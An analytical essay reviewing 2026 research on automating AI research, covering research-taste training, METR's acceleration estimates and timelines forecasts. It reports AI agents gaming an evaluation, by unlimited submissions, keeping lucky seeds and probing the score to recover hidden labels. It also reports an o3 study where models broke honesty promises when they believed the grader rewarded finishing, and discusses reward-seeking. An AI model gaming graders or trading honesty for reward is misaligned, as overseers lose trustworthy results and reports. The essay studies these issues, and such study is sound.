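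In the main experiment, a model with half a billion parameters labelled pairs of chat responses according to which was better. A model with four billion parameters then had to learn the task without seeing the correct labels. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered. If $a_w$ is the weak model's accuracy, $a_s$ is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and $a$ is its accuracy with the new method, the score is

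$$\frac{a-a_w}{a_s-a_w}.$$

For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour. Some of their successful methods used approaches the researchers had expected to fail.

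The comparison with human researchers is somewhat uneven, because they tuned known methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Agents also worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and they recommend testing the agents' methods on completely new data.

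Their own tests of this kind gave mixed results:

| New setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Checking mathematics answers, small models | Both of the methods they tried worked |
| Checking programs, small models | The best method worked, but the other failed |
| Judging chat responses, Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system | A third method added 0.5 points, which could be noise |

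Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't find the best way to apply the method to Sonnet 4. They also note that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of the data and models used to develop them. A high score on a small problem therefore doesn't show whether the research will be useful to a company.

#### Feedback and human direction

The score probably explains much of the difference from the projects that ended in rejected papers. Each training run took less than two hours, so an agent could learn quickly that an idea was bad and try another. The alarm agent also learned that its ideas had failed, but it had no score for judging whether a different framing of the problem would be better.

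Some of Wen and colleagues' early experiments suggest that planning is a poor substitute for this feedback. The agents made much less progress when the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, many of which sounded principled but failed in practice. The agents also did better without a fixed workflow, since they could run a small test of an idea before committing to full training. These results are preliminary because they come from development runs.

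People still supplied important judgment. They chose the problem and how to score it, and they gave each agent a different, loosely defined direction to explore. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training a model on its own predictions. They also progressed more slowly and finished with a lower score.

Wen and colleagues suggest that this kind of research may need diversity more than taste. If many agents try different ideas and a score identifies the best, nobody has to know in advance which will work. That seems right when an attempt takes two hours, but a team choosing a six-month project can't try hundreds of alternatives.

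Other studies have also found strong results on scored problems. The agent in *AIRA_2* (2026) kept improving on a set of machine learning competitions as it used more computation. Its designers first had to address such agents' tendency to raise their validation scores at the expense of performance on unseen data. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5 occasionally matched or beat the published human result in the best of three attempts. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score in TasteVal, models became about half as efficient, which also suggests that much of the agents' success depends on feedback.

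### Designing evaluations

If agents can optimise almost any reliable score, the hard part of research becomes finding a score worth optimising. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in AI safety research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. This bottleneck would matter less if agents were as good at designing evaluations as they are at optimising scores, but the first results suggest they aren't.

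*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR, covers both kinds of work. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, then tests which tasks models can complete. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, METR's original results showed that the length of task leading models could complete doubled every four months, which would be an eightfold increase in a year. In the November update, METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

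The update also included tasks that depend more on judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored them. According to Newsroom America, the researchers didn't consider any of the evaluations useful. Some may have needed only modest changes, so this doesn't show how far the models fell short. But it suggests that a company couldn't yet let its agents choose the measure for a new problem and expect results like those of Wen and colleagues.

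Agents that can't choose good measures may still speed up research by doing work that people can score. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines this possibility inside one company.

In another November task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR may have used Cooper and colleagues' rated arguments, since METR (2026) had included them in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5. On average, reasoning hadn't helped 2025 models with those arguments. The November result shows that newer models still trail people at this kind of judgment, but it doesn't show whether longer reasoning would narrow the gap.

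## Can training make longer reasoning useful for judgment?

Training can greatly improve some kinds of research judgment, so the gap between models' performance on judgment and on checkable tasks partly reflects what developers have trained them to do. It is much less clear that training makes longer reasoning more useful. In a study of journal decisions, models that answered without reasoning did far better than models that reasoned first. The training targets are also imperfect, since a model that learns to predict citations or get high scores from a grader may not learn to recognise good research.

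### Learning from citations

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which of two papers had more citations. A computer can check the answer, which is usually not possible for questions of judgment. They built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers posted online by the end of 2024. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and period, and one had clearly more citations.

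The model, which they call Scientific Judge, reads the two titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning and picks a paper. It does this eight times for each pair. Attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it picks the right paper and 0 if it doesn't, and the training algorithm compares the attempts with one another:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If two of the eight attempts are right, each right one gets a value of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then reinforces the right attempts. The model learns nothing from a pair when all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong.

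The largest gains in absolute accuracy came from weak models, but the version with 30 billion parameters did best:

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at the ICLR conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention, such as news and social media | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
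| Citations, biology papers | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

For these scores, a pair counts as correct only if the model picks the right paper in both presentation orders, so a model that guessed at random each time would score 25%. The smallest model scored 5.3% before training, probably because it mostly chose by position or failed to give a usable answer. Its rise to 61.9% after training therefore partly reflects learning to answer consistently.

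OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the main test, 1.1 points below the trained model. That gap is smaller than the standard error of about 1.7 points, so we can't say that the trained model was better. GPT-5.4 did better on computer science (87.5% against 83.5%) and worse on mathematics (84.8% against 89.7%). It is still impressive that a fairly small model did about as well as a frontier model on this task.

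The ICLR result is less impressive, because Tong and colleagues paired papers from the highest-rated tenth of submissions with papers from the lowest-rated tenth. The two papers in a pair were typically about six points apart on a ten-point scale. A model could do well on such pairs and still be unable to choose between two decent proposals.

This experiment tests the effect of training, not the effect of different amounts of reasoning. Tong and colleagues instructed the model to reason before answering, apparently both before and after training, and capped each response in training at 4,096 tokens. They didn't compare their judge with one trained to answer immediately, so its reasoning may have become more useful, or it may simply have learned what highly cited papers look like.

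### From a judge to a source of ideas

Tong and colleagues then used a small version of the judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research. The model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and writes eight follow-up ideas, each with a title and abstract. The judge compares each idea with the other seven, and the idea's reward is the share of those comparisons it wins.

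To test the result, they asked three general-purpose models which of two ideas would receive more citations, one from the model before training and one from after. They also trained a version using a judge that had never learned from citations. The table shows how often the trained 30-billion-parameter model won, with 50% meaning no improvement:

| Judge used in training | Papers from January to July | Papers from August to December |
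|---|---|---|
| Not trained on citations | 73.0% | 70.5% |
| Trained on citations | 81.5% | 83.0% |

Training on citations helped, but the ordinary judge produced most of the improvement. On the earlier papers, it accounted for 23 of the 31.5 points above 50%. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning to write proposals that language models rate highly, whether or not those models were trained on citations.

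A more basic weakness is that the test picked winners using the same question that had been used to assign rewards during training, and nobody carried out the ideas. In one published example, the winning abstract reports improvements on mathematics and programming tasks, although the model had run no experiments. One of the judges, Gemini 3 Pro, praised that proposal as "better-branded". The result shows that the model got better at writing abstracts that sound influential, which is only a small part of proposing good research.

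### Journal decisions without reasoning

Journals provide another record of scientific judgment. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, collected articles from eight fields and reduced each to a short pitch describing its question and theory, without the methods, results, authors or journal. A model had to predict which of four levels of journal had published the article, so guessing would score 25%.

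The researchers studied management most closely, with 120 test pitches and 4,479 training examples. They also asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to rate some of the pitches.

| Who judged the management pitches | Accuracy | Reasoned in writing first? |
|---|---|---|
| 11 frontier models, average | 31.1% | Yes |
| Individual experts, average | 36.2% | – |
| Majority of experts, on the 89 pitches without a tie | 41.6% | – |
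| Small model trained to reason about journal levels | 40.3% | Yes |
| Four models trained to give only the level | 55.0–59.2% | No |

The most accurate models didn't reason before answering. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned them (trained them further on examples) to produce a single label straight after reading the pitch. The models' advantage therefore comes from learned standards rather than longer reasoning. In the other seven fields, the best fine-tuned model scored between 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology.

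The models' confidence also helped identify which predictions were likely to be right. Across the eight fields, the 10% of predictions in which they were most confident were right 94.6% of the time on average. Such a model could handle the clear cases and leave the rest to people. Running one costs about a cent or less per 100 pitches, while the frontier models, which answered each question eight times, cost more than $10.

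Gong and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 with and without longer reasoning on 1,520 pitches from all eight fields. It scored 32.3% with reasoning off and 31.2% at high effort. The small drop might come from how they collected the answers, since they used the single most likely label in one case and eight written answers in the other. But 1,520 pitches should have been enough to detect a substantial gain from reasoning.

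#### Why 31% understates the frontier models

Much of the frontier models' poor performance came from using the scale badly. At high effort, GPT-5.5 put every management pitch in one of the two middle levels, so it couldn't have scored above 50% even if it had correctly rated every pitch that belonged in those levels. Six of the eleven frontier models never used the lowest level.

The models did much better when they only had to pick which of two pitches came from the better journal. GPT-5.2 at high effort was right on 78.7% of 300 pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 77.3%. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, scored 76.0% before fine-tuning and 84.3% after. Fine-tuning made GPT-4.1 usefully better at ranking ideas, but much of what the model learned was probably where one level ends and the next begins.

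#### Why the reasoning model may have done worse

Gong and colleagues suggest that the standards are tacit, so a model learns them better from examples than from reasoning it has to put into words. That may be right, but their way of rewarding the reasoning model offers another explanation. An answer earned 1 for the correct level, 0.3 for a neighbouring level and nothing otherwise. If the four levels were equally common in training, a model with no idea of the answer could expect

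$$\frac{1+0.3+0.3}{4}=0.40$$

from guessing a middle level, but only $(1+0.3)/4\approx 0.33$ from guessing the highest or lowest. The reward encouraged an unsure model to hedge, while the test gave no credit for a near miss. The fine-tuned models had no such conflict, because their training rewarded only the exact label.

Scientific Judge also had about 160 times as many training examples as the reasoning model. The reasoning model's failure is a reason for caution about training reasoning on a small set of judgments, but such training might still work with more data and a better reward.

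### Written rubrics and judges that reason

Most research decisions leave no record as convenient as a citation count. A developer can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have a judge model score each one. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$ and the judge gives it a score $s_k$ between 0 and 1, the reward is

$$r=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Suppose a rubric gives originality a weight of 3, feasibility 2 and clarity 1. An original, clear proposal that no team could carry out scores 4/6, or 0.67, while a feasible, clear but unoriginal one scores 0.5. Experts often disagree about how much originality should count relative to feasibility, and a model trained on the rubric will learn the developer's answer.

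*SciLENS* (2026) used rubric rewards to train an agent that finds and combines evidence from scientific papers. Over 1,200 training steps, its reward rose steeply and then levelled off near 80. The agent started at about 48 tool calls per task, soon made fewer, then explored more widely and finally became more efficient. Higher rewards evidently didn't require ever more tool calls. But the reward comes from the same rubrics the agent trained on, so its rise doesn't show whether an independent scientist would prefer the later reports.

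Writing a rubric also requires putting the standard into words. Gong and colleagues gave the frontier models a rubric for novelty and usefulness based on experts' criteria, and the models still did little better than chance at placing pitches. A shorter rubric and one that named lists of journals didn't close the gap either. On the safety proposals in TASTE, by contrast, the scoring guide raised Fable 5's score considerably. A written guide seems to help when it gives the model specific information about what the raters want, whereas general advice to value important and original work probably adds nothing new for a frontier model.

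The judge can also reason before it gives a score, as Scientific Judge does. This seems most promising when careful reading can settle the rubric's questions, such as whether the proposed experiment fits the budget or whether the conclusion follows from the results. It may not help with judging overall quality, because in the GPT-5.5 comparison a judge that reasoned at high effort was no better at recognising the articles that good journals had accepted.

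Longer reasoning by a judge is expensive, too. If each comparison took 1,000 tokens, comparing every pair among eight ideas for each of Scientific Thinker's 4,000 training papers would take 112 million tokens, and doubling the length of the judge's reasoning would add another 112 million. Unless the longer reasoning made the rewards noticeably more accurate, the developer would do better to spend the money on more papers or more expert ratings.

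### Learning fashion

Citations, journal decisions and rubric scores are proxies for good research. Citations favour well-known authors. Journals may prefer safe work to original work, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their models could inherit such biases. A model that learns a proxy perfectly will also learn its faults.

Suppose that the more cited of two papers is really the better one 70% of the time. A judge that predicts citations correctly 83% of the time, and is equally accurate whether or not citations are misleading, would pick the better paper

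$$0.83\times 0.70+0.17\times 0.30\approx 63\%$$

of the time. Even a perfect predictor of citations would only reach 70%. The true figures could be better than this if the judge is most accurate where citations reflect quality. They could also be worse if the easiest thing to learn about citations is which topics are popular.

Scientific Judge shows signs of the second problem. It predicted online attention about as well as it predicted citations, which we would expect from a model that has learned what gets noticed. In one published example, its explanation for a correct prediction relied partly on the topic's longevity and "citation momentum". Those are sensible reasons to expect citations, but a researcher choosing a project would also want to know whether the method is likely to work.

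Gong and colleagues' models may have learned another kind of shortcut. The management articles in the training data and the test came from the same 19 journals, so a model could learn which topics each journal tends to publish and infer the level from the topic. The researchers argue that the models didn't rely on surface cues, because untrained models did no better than chance. But an untrained model hasn't seen thousands of examples linking topics to levels, so it wouldn't have learned the shortcut. Testing the models on journals absent from training would be more convincing.

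### Learning to please the grader

A model could also learn to work out what its grader rewards. This is hard to detect, because a model that aims for good research and one that aims for a high score will behave alike as long as the grader rewards good research. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

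Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

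| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it predicted the grader would reward. Højmark and colleagues also found a rising trend across 14 programming tests, though its strength varied by test. These versions differ from the o3 that OpenAI released, and safety training might reduce the effect.

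A model that reasons for 10,000 tokens about a research proposal can use them to look for flaws, or to work out which phrases and topics its judge tends to score highly. Either could raise its score, but the second would not improve its research judgment. In mathematics, checking the answer exactly limits how much a model can gain by guessing what the grader tends to reward. A judge of research ideas is easier to exploit this way, and the developer may not notice because there is no independent score to compare with the judge's.

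#### Which habits spread

Models can pick up unwanted habits that are never directly rewarded. In a toy experiment, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) rewarded a simple simulated policy only for the hidden quality of its actions. Some actions also had an unrelated trait, which spread during training when it was more common among high-quality actions and declined when it was more common among poor ones. If ambitious claims are more common in highly cited abstracts, a model trained on citations would probably make more ambitious claims.

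The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a developer can forecast such changes. The forecast depends on how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning begins and on how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. In the textbook version of this kind of equation, a behaviour with a share $\pi$ and a reward advantage $g$ spreads according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}=c\,g,$$

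where $c$ is a constant that depends on the training method. A habit that starts in 1% of proposals has to raise its log-odds by 4.6 to reach half of them, and doubling its advantage halves the time this takes. A habit that never appears can't spread. A developer could therefore check the first few thousand proposals for exaggerated claims, see how the judge scores them, and correct the judge before the habit takes over.

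Training a model on many subjects might keep it from learning one field's fashions, but *Physics of RL*, a theoretical post, suggests that variety may also encourage the model to think about the grader. Working out what the grader wants can earn rewards in every subject, while knowing what economists admire earns them only in economics. In the post's toy model, more varied training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it was very rare at the start. The argument is plausible, but the toy model doesn't show how much variety this would take in a real model.

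### Evidence from unseen fields and years

The best reply to these objections is that the learned judgment carries over to cases the models never trained on. The 2025 papers in Tong and colleagues' test came out after the period covered by the training pairs. Some also came out after the underlying model's release, so it couldn't have been trained on them, and accuracy on those rose from 69.6% to 81.4%. The gains also persisted when both papers in a pair came from the same computer scientist in the same quarter, so fame can't fully explain them.

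Carrying over to other fields was harder. Tong and colleagues trained a separate copy of the judge only on computer science and compared it with the copy trained on all fields:

| Field | Gain from training on computer science only | Gain from training on all fields |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.4 points | 9.8 points |
| Physics | 6.5 points | 16.8 points |
| Other fields, such as economics and statistics | 7.2 points | 13.5 points |

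Between a third and a half of the gain remained, so the judge learned something more general than what is fashionable in computer science. The rest of the gain seems to depend on knowing the field.

Gong and colleagues found a similar pattern. A model trained on management articles from 2015–2020 scored 46.7% on articles from after June 2025, compared with 58.3% for one trained on recent articles. Its advantage over guessing was about two-thirds as large, even though it had less training data. But the model trained on recent articles kept only about a quarter of its advantage when tested in the other seven fields. The larger GPT-4.1 did better across fields, averaging 37.9%, but this was still far below its 55.0% in management.

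Some evidence also suggests that training on hard-to-define qualities can generalise. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded OpenAI models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements well beyond the subjects covered in training. The study concerns how models behave toward people, so it is only loosely relevant to choosing experiments.

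These results make it unlikely that the models merely memorised names or last year's topics. They give less reason to trust the proxies, because nearly every test uses another measure of how a research community received a paper. If researchers in many fields overrate bold claims, a model could learn to do the same and pass all these tests. Carrying out a sample of the ideas would be a better check, and Tong and colleagues propose this as future work.

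## How much would automated AI research gain?

If longer reasoning improves experiment design but not the choice of problems, it will probably speed up automated AI research only modestly. In a simple example, extra thinking that makes experiments 1.38 times as efficient makes a whole project only 1.16 times as fast, and a few poorly chosen projects could cancel that gain. AI already seems to speed up research at one leading company by much more, but nobody has shown how much of that speedup comes from longer reasoning or better judgment.

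### An illustrative project

Suppose, for illustration, that a research project takes 26 weeks, half spent on experiments and half on everything else, such as choosing the question, writing code and writing up the results. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5 keep thinking between experiments, it was an estimated 1.38 times as efficient as at ordinary max effort. The same gain would shorten the experiments from 13 weeks to 9.4 and the whole project from 26 weeks to 22.4.

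In general, if a share $f$ of the time goes to experiments and better design makes that part $m$ times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/m}.$$

With $f=0.5$ and $m=1.38$, $S$ is about 1.16. Even if perfect design cut experiment time to zero, the other 13 weeks would remain, so the project could not run more than twice as fast.

The 95% interval for the 1.38 figure gives a project speed between 0.92 and 1.37 times the original. The figure measures chip time, so the example assumes that the experimental half of the project is mostly waiting for chips.

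Better design becomes more valuable as other work gets faster. If coding agents cut the other 13 weeks to 3, experiments would take 13 of the remaining 16 weeks, and the same design improvement would make the project 1.29 times as fast. Something like this may already be happening. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they used to, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done. This assumes that the new code is as good and concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the estimate.

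### How a bad choice of problem cancels the gain

At the faster speed, the team finishes seven projects in 157 weeks, about the time six took at the original speed (156 weeks). If one more project in every seven turns out to be worthless, the gain disappears.

A faster team could produce fewer worthwhile results if a company, encouraged by its agents' skill at experiments, also let them choose the problems. If 60% of the researchers' projects were worthwhile but only 50% of the agents' were, the team would produce about 3% fewer worthwhile results despite working 1.16 times as fast. This wouldn't happen if people still chose the projects and chose them as well as before.

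Fast feedback can make up for a poor choice, because a team can drop a bad project early. Suppose each project starts with a one-week trial, followed by 25 weeks of work if the trial goes well. Let $q$ be the share of ideas that are worthwhile and $e$ the chance that a bad idea passes the trial, and assume that good ideas always pass. The average number of weeks per worthwhile result is then

$$\frac{1+25\,[\,q+(1-q)\,e\,]}{q}.$$

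The table compares a team that picks a worthwhile idea half the time with one that does so only a fifth of the time:

| Chance that a bad idea passes the trial | Weeks per worthwhile result, good chooser | Weeks per worthwhile result, poor chooser |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 30 |
| 50% | 39.5 | 80 |
| 100% | 52 | 130 |

If the trial exposes every bad idea, the poor chooser needs only three more weeks per result than the good one. If it exposes none, the poor chooser needs two and a half times as long, and shortening the trial barely helps. Even a trial that took no time would only reduce the 130 weeks to 125.

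The value of quick experiments depends on what they can reveal. Anthropic's agents could test an idea for supervising stronger models in under two hours because the researchers had given them a score to judge it by. A one-week trial can show that a method doesn't work, but is much less likely to show that nobody will need it.

### Putting TasteVal's trend into a forecast

Jaffe and Sherburn also applied their results to the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how quickly AI could improve itself, built by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In 51% of simulations with settings that the group's Daniel Kokotajlo chose in August 2026, improvements in research judgment were enough by themselves to make each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. That share rose to 88% when Jaffe and Sherburn substituted TasteVal's faster rate of improvement, and the median date for superintelligence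 moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts", and they assume that TasteVal's recent trend continues, that progress on its small tasks carries over to frontier research, and that the model's other settings are right. Most importantly, they assume that the choice of problems, which TasteVal doesn't test, improves as fast as experiment design.

That last assumption looks doubtful, because most models performed close to chance when choosing between safety proposals. Jaffe and Sherburn say their results are upper bounds if the skills they didn't measure improve more slowly. The trend also comes from new models, while longer reasoning gives any one model a single boost. Longer reasoning would change the rate of progress only if each new model benefited from it more than the last.

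### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

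The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. The results depend on how METR analysed the scores:

| Analysis | Rate of progress since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other reasonable methods | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

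METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

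Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they relied on redacted evidence, but it says that much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, which matters a great deal for forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion.

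METR has some independence from the company. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

The finding doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning or better judgment, because faster coding, more experiments and wiser choices would all raise the same index. Much of the evidence also involves tasks with clear answers, so progress could be slower on work that is harder to verify. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own evidence that AI progress sped up after the first reasoning models appeared in 2024.

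### What a doubling implies about researchers

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. A model's capabilities depend on both training compute and the methods for using it, she reasons, so if only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress.

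Better methods in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important, so the rate at which methods improve is proportional to

$$\sqrt{L\times C},$$

where $L$ is labour and $C$ is computing power for experiments. With $C$ unchanged, making methods improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. This is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumed formula.

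The same formula gives another way to value longer reasoning. Better experiment design acts like extra computing power, so a 1.38-fold gain in efficiency would make methods improve about 1.17 times as fast. That nearly matches the illustrative project, but the two calculations diverge for larger gains:

| Gain in experimental efficiency | Speed-up with half the time fixed | Speed-up under Cotra's formula |
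|---|---|---|
| 1.38 times | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 4 times | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| No limit | 2 | No limit |

In the illustrative project, every step has to happen, so the steps that don't get faster eventually limit the overall speedup. In Cotra's formula, very efficient experiments can make up for a shortage of labour. Neither calculation treats the choice of problem separately. If better experiments can't make up for a badly chosen problem, the illustrative project is the better guide to how much judgment matters.

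### Whether judgment will limit automated research

METR's finding persuaded several forecasters that fully automated AI research is close. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

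In the simulations from their forecast that matched METR's estimate of AI's contribution, AI's research judgment in September 2026 typically equalled that of a median human researcher. They inferred this from the speed of progress rather than measuring it directly. The estimate is more consistent with Opus 5.5's strong results on TasteVal than with models' weak results at choosing between safety proposals.

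The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel also changed his mind. He recently expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He bases this partly on progress in checkable fields.

One argument for such forecasts is that AI companies may not need good judgment at every step, because much of their work can be scored quickly and agents can try many ideas. The records of those attempts would also help agents predict the results of later experiments.

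People could also keep choosing the problems while agents do everything else. Anthropic gives this as a reason for building its automated alignment researchers, since handing them well-specified problems would free people for the vaguer, riskier projects that need human judgment most. On this view, agents with poor judgment could still speed up research a great deal.

Others expect open-ended work to remain much harder to automate. Sayash Kapoor co-led the study in which agents with large budgets wrote two rejected papers. According to Newsroom America, he wasn't surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks, and he said researchers need to do much more work to understand these abilities. The models' failure to design useful evaluations is a particular concern for the argument about quick scores, because somebody has to choose what to score.

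In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become better than any human at the engineering needed to train AI on many chips. Lambert argues that this will make experiments much easier but won't make the resulting models dramatically different, and that good ideas may become more valuable than good execution. Likewise, in the illustrative project, the work that doesn't speed up takes a growing share of the time.

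The disagreement is partly about how much of research work is judgment. If choosing directions took 10% of researchers' time before AI, and AI speeds up everything else without limit, researchers could become at most ten times as productive. Cotra thinks a gain of about that size has already happened. If Cotra is right, either choosing directions took up less than a tenth of the work or AI is already helping with it.

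Jaffe and Sherburn found that the amount of human work also matters in an economic model of self-improving AI. If AI directed all the experiments and no research money went to people, TasteVal's trend would make progress in methods self-sustaining for most of the plausible range of one uncertain parameter. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, progress would be self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all if experiments took up more than about 30% of spending.

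Disagreements over timing involve more than research judgment. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo gives a more than 50% chance that AI will surpass every human expert through an intelligence explosion before 2029, while researcher Ege Erdil gives about 20%. Both consider the possibility serious enough to plan for.

METR's assessment can't settle whether weak judgment will become the limit, because leading AI companies don't yet seem to let agents set research priorities. The current speed-up suggests that agents can accelerate research while people choose its direction, but it is little evidence of what would happen if agents chose the direction too.
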